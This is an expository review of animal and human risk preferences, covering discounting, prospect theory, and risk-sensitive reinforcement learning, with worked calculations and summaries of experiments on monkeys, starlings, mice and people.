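Rhesus macaques in laboratories usually prefer gambles. *Contextual Factors Explain Risk-Seeking Preferences in Rhesus Monkeys* (Heilbronner and Hayden, 2013) reviews experiments in which monkeys chose between a medium squirt of juice and an even chance of a large or small one. Across hundreds of thousands of trials, eight monkeys in one laboratory preferred the gamble. Some continued to choose it when the chance of winning was only one third, which made its average reward smaller than the medium squirt.

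A convex utility function, in which each further drop is worth more than the last, would explain a preference for gambles. To test this, the researchers offered the monkeys a choice between a random gamble and an option that alternated predictably between the same two amounts. Both gave the same mix of large and small squirts, so a utility function that depended only on the amount would value them equally. The monkeys strongly preferred the random gamble. They only weakly preferred the alternating option to a fixed amount, which suggests that convex utility explains only a small part of their preference for gambles.

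The energy budget rule is also an unlikely explanation. The monkeys made hundreds or thousands of choices a day, so their total reward for the day would have been close to its mean whichever option they chose. They were never close to starving, and in unpublished data their preference for gambles did not change as they became full.

Heilbronner and Hayden instead attribute the preference to the design of these experiments. The stakes are tiny, at about one two-thousandth of a monkey's daily intake, which they compare to 6 cents for an average American. The choices come a few seconds apart, and the monkeys learn the odds from experience. People also tend to be less risk-averse under such conditions. When the experimenters lengthened the pause between trials to 90 seconds, two monkeys that had preferred the gamble became indifferent.

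Later work by the same researchers gives this explanation some support. In an experiment they published in 2016, macaques gambled more when they had learned the odds from experience than when pictures indicated them. In a 2019 study that Hayden co-wrote, macaques foraging freely in a large enclosure were risk-averse. But Xu and Kralik found risk-seeking in several procedures, so the three factors may not explain all of it.

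Small changes in procedure affect other species too. Gorillas and orangutans were indifferent to risk when a reward might be under a single cup, but preferred the gamble when it was under one of several cups, even though the probabilities were the same. Results can also vary widely within a species. Across eight experiments, pigeons kept at 80 to 85% of their normal weight were risk-averse, indifferent or risk-seeking about equally often. A species' utility function therefore can't be reliably inferred from one experiment, and a function fitted in one task may not predict choices in another.

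### Variable delays

Animals choose much more consistently when the delay to a reward varies than when the amount does. Kacelnik and Bateson found that animals almost always prefer a variable delay to a fixed one with the same mean. Among experiments that did not change energy budgets, the only exception used a procedure in which a rat could detect a long wait and switch levers. Experiments that changed the animals' energy or water budgets did not convincingly reverse the preference. Houston and Rosenström tentatively conclude that attitudes to variable amounts and variable delays may be separate phenomena.

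Expected discounted reward predicts this preference without any further assumption. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after 10 steps is worth $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$. An even chance of waiting 1 step or 19 steps has the same mean delay but is worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.9^{1} + 0.9^{19}\right) \approx 0.52$$

The standard agent is indifferent to variability in the amount of reward but prefers variable timing. Its preference for variable timing arises because $\gamma^d$ is convex in the delay $d$. Each additional step of delay removes less value than the one before, so shortening a wait gains more than lengthening it by the same amount loses.

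Taking later meals into account doesn't change this preference. Let $m$ be the expected discount on a meal, here 0.35 or 0.52, and suppose that each meal of size $r$ is followed by a pause of $T$ steps before the next choice. The value $V$ of always choosing the same option satisfies $V = m\,(r + \gamma^T V)$, so

$$V = \frac{m\,r}{1 - m\,\gamma^T}$$

which increases with $m$. By contrast, an animal that maximised its long-run rate of food without discounting would care only about the mean delay. The preference for variable delays is evidence against that older model of foraging, but it favours the discounted one.

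#### Where hyperbolic discounting fits better

In *Preferences for Fixed and Variable Food Sources* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1995), starlings chose between five units of food after 20 seconds and the same amount after a delay of either 2.5 or 60.5 seconds. They chose the variable delay more often, even though it averaged 31.5 seconds. When the amount varied instead, between three and seven units, they were risk-averse or indifferent.

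An exponential discounter prefers the variable delay here only if its discount factor is below about 0.97 per second. At that rate, food five minutes away loses 99.99% of its value, so the bird would rather have one unit of food now than nearly 10,000 units in five minutes. This resembles Rabin's argument about small gambles, because in both cases a curve steep enough to explain choices on a small scale has absurd consequences on a larger one.

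Hyperbolic discounting avoids this problem. It gives a reward of 1 after a delay $d$ a value of

$$\frac{1}{1 + kd}$$

where $k$ measures impatience. This curve falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A value of $k$ just above 0.024 per second is enough to make the variable delay better for the starlings, and such a bird would wait five minutes for a little over eight units instead of taking one now.

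A further experiment by Bateson and Kacelnik (1996) also points towards a hyperbola. They found that starlings value an option by dividing the amount by the time for each outcome and then averaging these rates, instead of dividing the average amount by the average time. For a fixed amount, each rate is a hyperbolic function of the delay. In the choice above, the fixed delay gives 5/20, or 0.25 units per second. The variable delay gives 2 units per second after a short wait and 0.08 after a long one, which average 1.04. Dividing the amount by the mean delay would give only 0.16 for the variable option, and the bird would choose the fixed delay.

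The birds also left some of the time intervals out of this calculation. An exponential discounter would partly do the same, because a pause after a meal only postpones later meals, which are already discounted. But hyperbolic discounting makes plans inconsistent over time, as the extra discount on the future did in an earlier section, so the Bellman equation with a constant $\gamma$ can't represent it.

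Neither kind of discounting fully explains the preference for variable delays. Bateson and Kacelnik (1997), in *Starlings' preferences for predictable and unpredictable delays to food*, tested whether unpredictability itself matters. Houston and Rosenström report that the birds preferred random delays to regularly alternating ones with similar means and variances. Like the macaques that preferred random squirts of juice to alternating ones, the starlings may have been attracted by the uncertainty.

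### Mice that may fear the worst case

Experiments with small amounts of food reveal little about worst-case preferences, because the worst result is an empty dish. The risk of being eaten is more relevant. Shen, Dayan and Langdon (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, used CVaR to model how 26 mice behaved around a new object in a familiar arena. The data came from an earlier experiment by Akiti and colleagues.

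All the mice first approached the object cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. Twelve later became confident and then lost interest, five became confident and stayed interested, and nine never became confident. The model has to explain why some mice took so long to discover that the object was harmless.

In the model, a mouse gains information by approaching the object but also imagines that a predator might detect and kill it. A confident approach brings more information but carries a greater risk of death. Each safe visit lowers the mouse's estimate of the danger. The mouse evaluates its options with a nested CVaR, so a mouse with a low $\alpha$ gives extra weight to being caught. The behaviour of timid mice generally fitted a low $\alpha$ and a strong initial belief that long visits were dangerous. These mice made only short visits, so they learned little about whether longer ones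 were safe.

This doesn't show that the mice cared especially about the worst case. Shen and colleagues found that a risk-neutral model, with $\alpha = 1$ for every mouse, fitted the full range of behaviour equally well if each mouse could have its own beliefs about the danger, whereas a model in which all mice had the same beliefs and differed only in $\alpha$ could not reproduce their behaviour. The beliefs had more parameters than $\alpha$, six for each mouse, which partly explains why varying them gave a better fit. Still, the data give no reason to prefer a CVaR objective to ordinary expected return.

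As an earlier section showed, a dislike of bad luck can be hard to distinguish from distrust of the probabilities. The mice are an example, since a timid mouse may expect a predator or may give extra weight to an unlikely one. A better experiment would let the animals learn the exact probability of a mildly unpleasant event before they chose. If some still avoided it more than its expected unpleasantness justified, pessimistic beliefs would no longer be a good explanation, but a curved utility function might still be one.

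## Human choice and learning under risk

An experimenter can tell people the exact odds of a gamble, which rules out imprecise memories and unlucky samples, two explanations that complicate the animal results. If people who know the odds still don't maximize expected return, the cause is probably how they value outcomes or weigh probabilities.

### Choices from described odds

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky used this method in *Prospect Theory* (1979), a study of choices between imaginary sums in Israeli pounds. Between 72 and 95 people answered each of these questions:

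| Gamble | Alternative | Chose the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4,000 | win 3,000 for sure | 20% |
| 80% chance of losing 4,000 | lose 3,000 for sure | 92% |
| 0.1% chance of winning 5,000 | win 5 for sure | 72% |
| 0.1% chance of losing 5,000 | lose 5 for sure | 17% |

An agent that maximised expected money would choose differently from most people in the first two rows, where the gambles have means of plus and minus 3,200, and would be indifferent in the last two. Most people avoided risk when a gain was likely and sought it when a loss was likely, and both tendencies reversed when the probability was tiny.

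Another pair of questions described the same choice in two ways. Some participants imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a sure gain of 500 and an even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing. Others imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between a sure loss of 500 and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups were therefore choosing between a sure total of 1,500 and an even chance of ending with 1,000 or 2,000. Yet 84% of the first group took the sure amount, while 69% of the second group gambled.

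Kahneman and Tversky explained these results with prospect theory. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point, usually what they have now, and a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases, which is called loss aversion. They also replace each probability $p$ with a decision weight $w(p)$, which is too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated the typical shape of these functions from the choices of 25 students:

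$$v(x) = \begin{cases} x^{0.88} & \text{for gains} \\ -2.25\,(-x)^{0.88} & \text{for losses} \end{cases} \qquad w(p) = \frac{p^{\,0.61}}{\big(p^{\,0.61} + (1-p)^{0.61}\big)^{1/0.61}}$$

This $w$ is for gains; for losses, the exponent is 0.69 instead of 0.61. A 10% chance of a gain counts as 19%, and a 90% chance counts as 71%. With these numbers, the even chance of 11 or 0 is as good as a sure 4.1, so a typical person takes the sure 5. An even chance of losing 11 or losing nothing is as bad as a sure loss of 4.5, so the same person prefers that gamble to a sure loss of 5.

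Loss aversion has the largest effect on gambles that could bring either a gain or a loss. Someone with these parameters would refuse a coin flip that could lose them 10 unless it could also win them at least 27. They would accept a coin flip between losing 100 and gaining 275, so their caution about small stakes does not lead to the absurd refusals of large gambles that Rabin derived.

The original samples were small and the money was imaginary, so replication matters. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) asked 4,098 people in 19 countries the 1979 questions, changing only the currencies and amounts. They replicated the results for 94% of the questions, although the effects were often somewhat weaker.

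*Limited or Biased* (2022), a paper on modelling irrational investors, describes how prospect theory changes both the values and the probabilities in an expected-utility calculation. The standard model can accommodate the changed values, because a reward can be a curved function of a gain or loss, and steeper for losses, provided the state records the reference point. But no reward function can reproduce the decision weights that replace the probabilities, because they violate the independence axiom. These weights also allow prospect theory to fit the Allais choices.

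### Learning the odds by trying

People often choose differently when they have to discover the odds themselves than when they are told the odds. Hertwig and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, described the options to half of their participants. The others saw two unlabelled buttons and could sample from each as often as they liked before making a single choice.

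| Gamble | Sure amount | Chose the gamble, odds described | Chose the gamble, odds sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 32 | 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 80% chance of 4 | 3 | 36% | 88% |

In the first row, the rare event is winning 32, and in the second it is getting nothing. In both cases, people who had sampled the options chose as if the rare event mattered less.

Much of this difference comes from small samples. A typical participant drew about seven times from each button. Someone who draws seven times from an option with a 10% chance of 32 has a 48% chance of never seeing that prize, and people who haven't seen it have no reason to gamble on it. But Ungemach, Chater and Stewart (2009) ensured that people's samples matched the true probabilities and still found some underweighting of rare events.

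Memory can also distort experience in favour of a gamble. Ludvig, Madan and Spetch (2014) let people learn from experience about fixed and variable options with the same mean, some for gains and some for losses. Participants gambled more for gains than for losses, the reverse of the usual pattern when the odds are described. The researchers suggest that people remember the best and worst outcomes of a session most readily, so the gamble with the largest gain looks better than it is and the one with the largest loss looks worse.

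Prospect theory's decision weights therefore depend on how people get their information. A model fitted to described gambles may predict the wrong choice for someone who has learned by trial and error, the situation reinforcement learning describes.

### Learning more from disappointment

A learner can become risk-averse even if its reward is exactly the amount it receives. Ordinary learning rules move an estimate towards each new outcome by a fixed fraction of the prediction error. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, proposed transforming these errors during learning instead of transforming the return. In their rule, a number $\kappa$ between −1 and 1 makes the learner respond differently to good and bad surprises. If $V$ is the current estimate, $x$ the outcome and $\eta$ the basic learning rate, then

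$$V \leftarrow V + \begin{cases} \eta\,(1-\kappa)\,(x - V) & \text{if } x > V \\ \eta\,(1+\kappa)\,(x - V) & \text{if } x \leq V \end{cases}$$

Suppose the outcome is 0 or 1 with equal probability and $\kappa = 0.5$. If the estimate is 0.5, a win raises it by $0.25\,\eta$ and a loss lowers it by $0.75\,\eta$, so it tends to fall. It stops falling where the average change is zero:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-\kappa)(1-V) - \tfrac{1}{2}(1+\kappa)V = 0, \quad\text{which gives}\quad V = \frac{1-\kappa}{2}$$

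With $\kappa = 0.5$ this is 0.25, half the true mean. The estimate fluctuates around this level if the learning rate stays constant, and converges to it if the rate shrinks at a suitable pace. A sure reward causes no lasting prediction errors, so the learner values it correctly whatever $\kappa$ is. This learner therefore prefers a sure reward of 0.3 to the gamble, whose mean is 0.5.

For the gamble of 11 or 0, the estimate settles at $5.5\,(1-\kappa)$. The learner takes the sure 5 if $\kappa$ exceeds 1/11, which requires a disappointment to change the estimate only 20% more than an equally large pleasant surprise does. A negative $\kappa$ makes the learner seek risk.

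The rule violates independence, as the worst-case rules do, so it is not equivalent to maximising expected utility. With $\kappa = 0.1$, the learner values the gamble at 4.95 and prefers the sure 5. If a coin toss decides whether the learner gets its chosen option or 20 instead, the gamble becomes worth 12.03 and the sure option 11.75, so the preference reverses.

Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, extended the rule to other transformations of the prediction error. (The first author is not the Shen of the mouse study.) For an increasing function $u$ with $u(0) = 0$, the estimate settles where

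$$\mathbb{E}[\,u(X - V)\,] = 0$$

The function $u$ applies to the difference between the outcome $X$ and the learner's expectation, so the expectation serves as the reference point. In tasks with several steps, $X$ is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Shen and colleagues proved that the estimates converge if the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, the learning rates shrink at a suitable rate, and the slope of $u$ stays between two positive limits.

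Because the rule applies at every step, the risk aversion it produces accumulates, as with nested risk measures. For a series of ten tosses worth 0 or 1 each, a learner with $\kappa = 0.5$ learns a value of 2.5 if it observes the tosses one at a time, but 4.3 if it observes only the total.

#### Tests with slot machines and investments

Niv, Edlund and colleagues (2012), in *Neural Prediction Errors Reveal a Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement-Learning Process in the Human Brain*, tested the rule with 16 people and five on-screen slot machines. One machine always paid 20 cents, one always paid 40, two paid nothing, and one paid 0 or 40 cents with equal probability. Participants learned the payoffs only by playing, and kept what they won. In 30 of the main session's 234 trials, they chose between the sure 20 cents and the gamble.

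On many trials only one machine was available, so participants kept learning about the gamble even if they disliked it, which limited the hot stove effect. Every eight plays of the gamble also included exactly four wins. Even so, most people preferred the sure 20 cents, a few preferred the gamble, and individuals' preferences changed between sessions.

The researchers compared three models of learning: an ordinary learner, one that applied a utility function to each payoff, and one that used separate learning rates for good and bad surprises. The model with separate learning rates fitted significantly better than the ordinary model for 14 of the 16 participants, while the utility model did so for only six. The model with separate learning rates also fitted better than the utility model for 15 participants.

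People whose fitted learning rates were higher for disappointments than for better-than-expected outcomes were also more risk-averse (r = 0.90). The researchers estimated those learning rates from the same choices that showed the risk aversion, so this correlation is less impressive than it looks. The curvature of the utility function was just as closely related to risk aversion, with a rank correlation of −0.91.

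The models differ in how they explain someone treating the gamble as worth only 10 cents. The asymmetric rule produces this value if bad surprises have three times the effect of good ones, and it still values the sure 40 cents at 40. With the utility function, the gamble is worth half the utility of 40 cents, so 40 cents would have to be worth no more than 20. But when one machine was clearly better, participants chose it 95% of the time in the last session, so they evidently knew that 40 cents was better than 20.

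Niv and colleagues also used brain scans to estimate how each participant valued the machines, based on activity in the nucleus accumbens, where signals resembled prediction errors in this task. People with a stronger preference for the sure 20 cents showed a larger difference between the estimated neural values of the two options (r = 0.60). The neural values of the sure payoffs did not curve in a way that matched people's attitudes to risk. This null result is consistent with the asymmetric rule, but the researchers acknowledge that it is inconclusive. The sample of 16 people is also small for correlations of this kind. The experiment had only one gamble, so it could not test whether the rule predicts the effect of changing the variance.

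In the experiment by Shen and colleagues, 30 young adults played 80 rounds of an investment game. In each round they chose three times how much to invest, from 0 to 3 euros. Larger and smaller investments led to different later choices. People who always invested 2 or 3 euros could expect to gain 90 per round, while those who always invested 0 or 1 could expect to lose 9.75. In the last 60 trials, 17 participants mostly followed the best path, six mostly followed the worst, and seven had no clear preference.

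The researchers compared models with a score that penalises extra parameters. Their rule scored 500 points better than ordinary learning, while a utility function applied to each reward scored only 23 points better. This is strong evidence that prediction errors had unequal effects in this game, but weaker evidence that the losing participants disliked variance in their total winnings. The mean of the best path was more than six of its standard deviations above the mean of the worst, so hardly any degree of caution about the total would justify choosing the worst. These participants may have been cautious at each step, and they may never have learned what the best path offered, since small investments led away from it.

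For most participants, $u$ became flatter as errors grew in either direction. They were risk-averse about good surprises and risk-seeking about bad ones, as in prospect theory. But such a function has the opposite effect on probabilities from prospect theory's decision weights. If $u$ is the square root of the size of the error, with a minus sign for bad surprises, a reward of 1 with probability $p$ is worth

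$$V = \frac{p^2}{p^2 + (1-p)^2}$$

A 10% chance is then worth only 0.012, and a 90% chance is worth 0.988. The learner underweights rare events, as people tend to do when they learn from experience.

Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), in *An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, predicted from a theory of dopamine that people would take more risks just after a good surprise and fewer just after a bad one, and confirmed this in a choice experiment. Neither curved utility nor changing learning rates could explain the result. A fixed asymmetry between good and bad surprises is therefore at best part of the mechanism.

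Mahajan and Seymour (2026), in *Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning*, group the asymmetric rule with variance penalties, which they criticise for treating good and bad surprises as equally undesirable. This objection does not apply to the asymmetric rule, because for any $\kappa$ below 1, improving a possible outcome always raises the value of the gamble.

#### Expecting to choose badly

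Ordinary learning rules assume that the agent will choose the best available action later. Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of anxiety by Zorowitz and colleagues that drops this assumption. It values the next state by a mixture of its best and worst actions, where $Q(s,b)$ is the estimated value of taking action $b$ in state $s$:

$$V(s) = (1-\beta)\max_b Q(s,b) + \beta \min_b Q(s,b)$$

Suppose a person can leave a corridor at any point or move a step closer to a danger worth −10. With $\beta = 0$, every point in the corridor has a value of 0, because the person expects to leave in time. With $\beta = 0.5$ and no discounting, the value is −5 next to the danger, −2.5 one step further back and −1.25 two steps further back. The person comes to fear places far from the danger and may avoid the corridor altogether.

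The model explains precisely how fear can spread, but it does not show that anxious people care more about the worst case than others do. A high $\beta$ represents the belief that one will fail to avoid future danger. As with the timid mice, pessimistic beliefs can produce the same avoidance as greater concern about the worst case.

### Risk and reward distributions in the brain

A group of asymmetric learners can store more information about a reward than a single learner can. Suppose three cells learn about a reward that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each cell has one learning rate for good surprises and another for bad ones, and the rate for good surprises makes up 10% of the sum of the two in the first cell, 50% in the second and 90% in the third. The cells' values settle at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. If the reward is always 0.5, all three settle at 0.5. The average value is the same in both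 cases, but the spread between the values depends on how variable the reward is.

Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, found evidence that dopamine neurons in mice encode a distribution of possible rewards. These neurons fire more than usual when a reward is better than predicted and less when it is worse. If they all used the same prediction, they would switch from one response to the other at the same size of reward, but some switched at small rewards and others only at large ones. The neurons that switched at larger rewards also responded more strongly to good surprises than to bad ones, as a distributional code predicts. The researchers could reconstruct the approximate distribution of rewards from the neurons' responses.

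Two studies from 2025 extended this work. Lowet and colleagues recorded from the striatum, a region that receives dopamine signals, while mice smelled odours that predicted rewards with different means and variances. The activity reflected both the mean and the variance. Destroying the dopamine inputs disrupted the information about the distribution but not about the mean. Sousa and colleagues found that dopamine neurons also differ in how steeply they discount delayed rewards, so together they carry information about both the timing and size of future rewards.

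None of this shows that choice depends on anything beyond the mean. In the example of the three cells, a circuit that averages their values would assign the same value to the gamble and the sure 0.5. It would produce risk aversion only if it gave the pessimistic cells more weight. Lowet and colleagues' mice did not choose between options. A brain might also store the distribution because doing so improves learning, as it does for some artificial agents that maximise expected return.

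Other experiments suggest that the brain represents risk separately from value. *Economic risk coding by single neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex* describes neurons in monkeys that respond to a risk prediction error, the difference between the risk an animal encounters and the risk it predicted. *Human Insula Activation Reflects Risk Prediction Errors As Well As Risk* (Preuschoff, Quartz and Bossaerts, 2008) reports similar signals in the human insula, a region of the cortex. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error* (Kim, Hellrung and colleagues, 2025), 41 people rated cues and outcomes, and the front of the insula tracked risk prediction errors based on their ratings.

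An agent that weighed mean against variance would need such signals, but an agent that cared only about the mean might need them too. Preuschoff and colleagues point out that predictions of risk can also regulate learning. A worker learns little from a payment 10 euros above average if the job's pay varies wildly, but a lot if the job has always paid the same. Even a learner that is indifferent to risk can therefore use the usual variability to adjust its estimate by the right amount.

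### Hunger, targets and poor surroundings

People's attitudes to risk also change with their circumstances. Symmonds and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers 200 choices between pairs of money lotteries before and after a meal. The meal changed how willing they were to take risks, and the changes were related to hormones that signal hunger and energy reserves. The researchers considered the direction of these changes consistent with models of animal feeding. If money is the reward, the standard model does not predict that eating will affect these choices.

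The effect of a target is easier to explain. *Foraging in a non-foraging task* (Mochizuki, Harasawa and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Kolling and colleagues in which people made eight risky choices and kept their winnings only if the total reached a target. Participants took more risks when they needed more points per remaining choice. An agent that maximises expected reward would do the same if its state recorded the points still needed and the choices left, as with the driver who has to arrive on time.

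Mochizuki and colleagues removed the target and had participants choose, in each trial, between taking 10 points and accepting a gamble with stated odds. Most gambles had a low chance of success in a poor environment and a high chance in a rich one. The researchers compared how often people accepted the gambles that appeared in both.

| Group in the first experiment | First environment | Second environment |
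|---|---|---|
| Poor, then rich | 66% | 57% |
| Rich, then poor | 51% | 56% |

People accepted the same gambles more often in poor environments, and also more often if their previous environment had been poor. In a second experiment, the difference between environments was in the same direction but smaller (58% against 53%).

The researchers explain this with fitness maximisation, the idea behind the energy budget rule. They suggest that people respond emotionally to money as they do to food. They contrast fitness maximisation with utility maximisation, although survival can itself serve as a utility function, as Houston and Rosenström argued about the juncos.

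The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Participants had no survival threshold to reach, so gambling more in a poor environment did not help them meet a need. If they were following the energy budget rule anyway, their accumulated points should have mattered, because points already earned reduce the need for more. People did gamble slightly less as their points increased. But Mochizuki and colleagues' simulations still reproduced the differences between environments when they left out accumulated points. The simulations failed to reproduce those differences without the two variables that compared a gamble's odds with typical odds in the current environment, and the current environment with the previous one.

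A simpler explanation is that people judge a gamble by contrast with the others around it. A 50% chance looks good among gambles that usually succeed 40% of the time and poor among gambles that usually succeed 60% of the time. Mochizuki and colleagues acknowledge that learning models with adjustable reference points could probably explain the mechanism. They also acknowledge that they didn't test any of these models or measure participants' needs. Fitness may still explain why people judge options by contrast, but the experiment doesn't show that it does.

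### Do irrational choices refute a theory of goals?

All of this is evidence against expected discounted reward as a prediction of human choice, at least if reward is money. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, as when a chess player blunders but still wants to win.

The reply fits some of the evidence well. Niv and colleagues told their participants to win as much as possible and paid them according to their winnings. If participants avoided the gamble because disappointments influenced their estimates too much, they were pursuing a goal that a reward can express, but pursuing it badly. The same is true of someone who rejects an option because a small sample happened to miss its best outcome. Giving opposite answers to two descriptions of the same final sums also looks like a mistake, since few people would want their choices to depend on the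 wording.

Preferences that people keep after thinking about them are harder to dismiss. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that many participants continued to violate independence after reading arguments for it. In *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), Nielsen and Rehbeck found more support for the axioms. They asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then showed them where their lottery choices broke those rules, and many revised their choices to comply. So some violations are errors by people's own standards, but others may express what they want.

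Bowling and colleagues state that their theorem presumes that all goals can be rationally expressed, meaning expressed in accordance with their axioms. Distinguishing goals from behaviour answers one kind of evidence against this presumption but gives no reason to accept it. Someone who rejects the independence axiom on reflection has a goal that the theorem does not cover, and calling that person irrational assumes the point in dispute.

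The reply also makes it harder to infer goals from behaviour, because a researcher then needs an independent account of which choices are mistakes.

Choices alone may not show whether a person values certainty or has underestimated a risky option, which is a practical problem for anyone who wants to learn a reward function from human behaviour. Suppose a person always chooses a machine that pays 20 cents over one that pays 0 or 40. If they value certainty, a system acting for them should avoid similar gambles. If they only want money and have underestimated the second machine, the system should accept any gamble with a higher mean. Telling the person the exact odds would help distinguish these cases, because an aversion caused by biased learning should then weaken, while a considered preference for certainty should remain.
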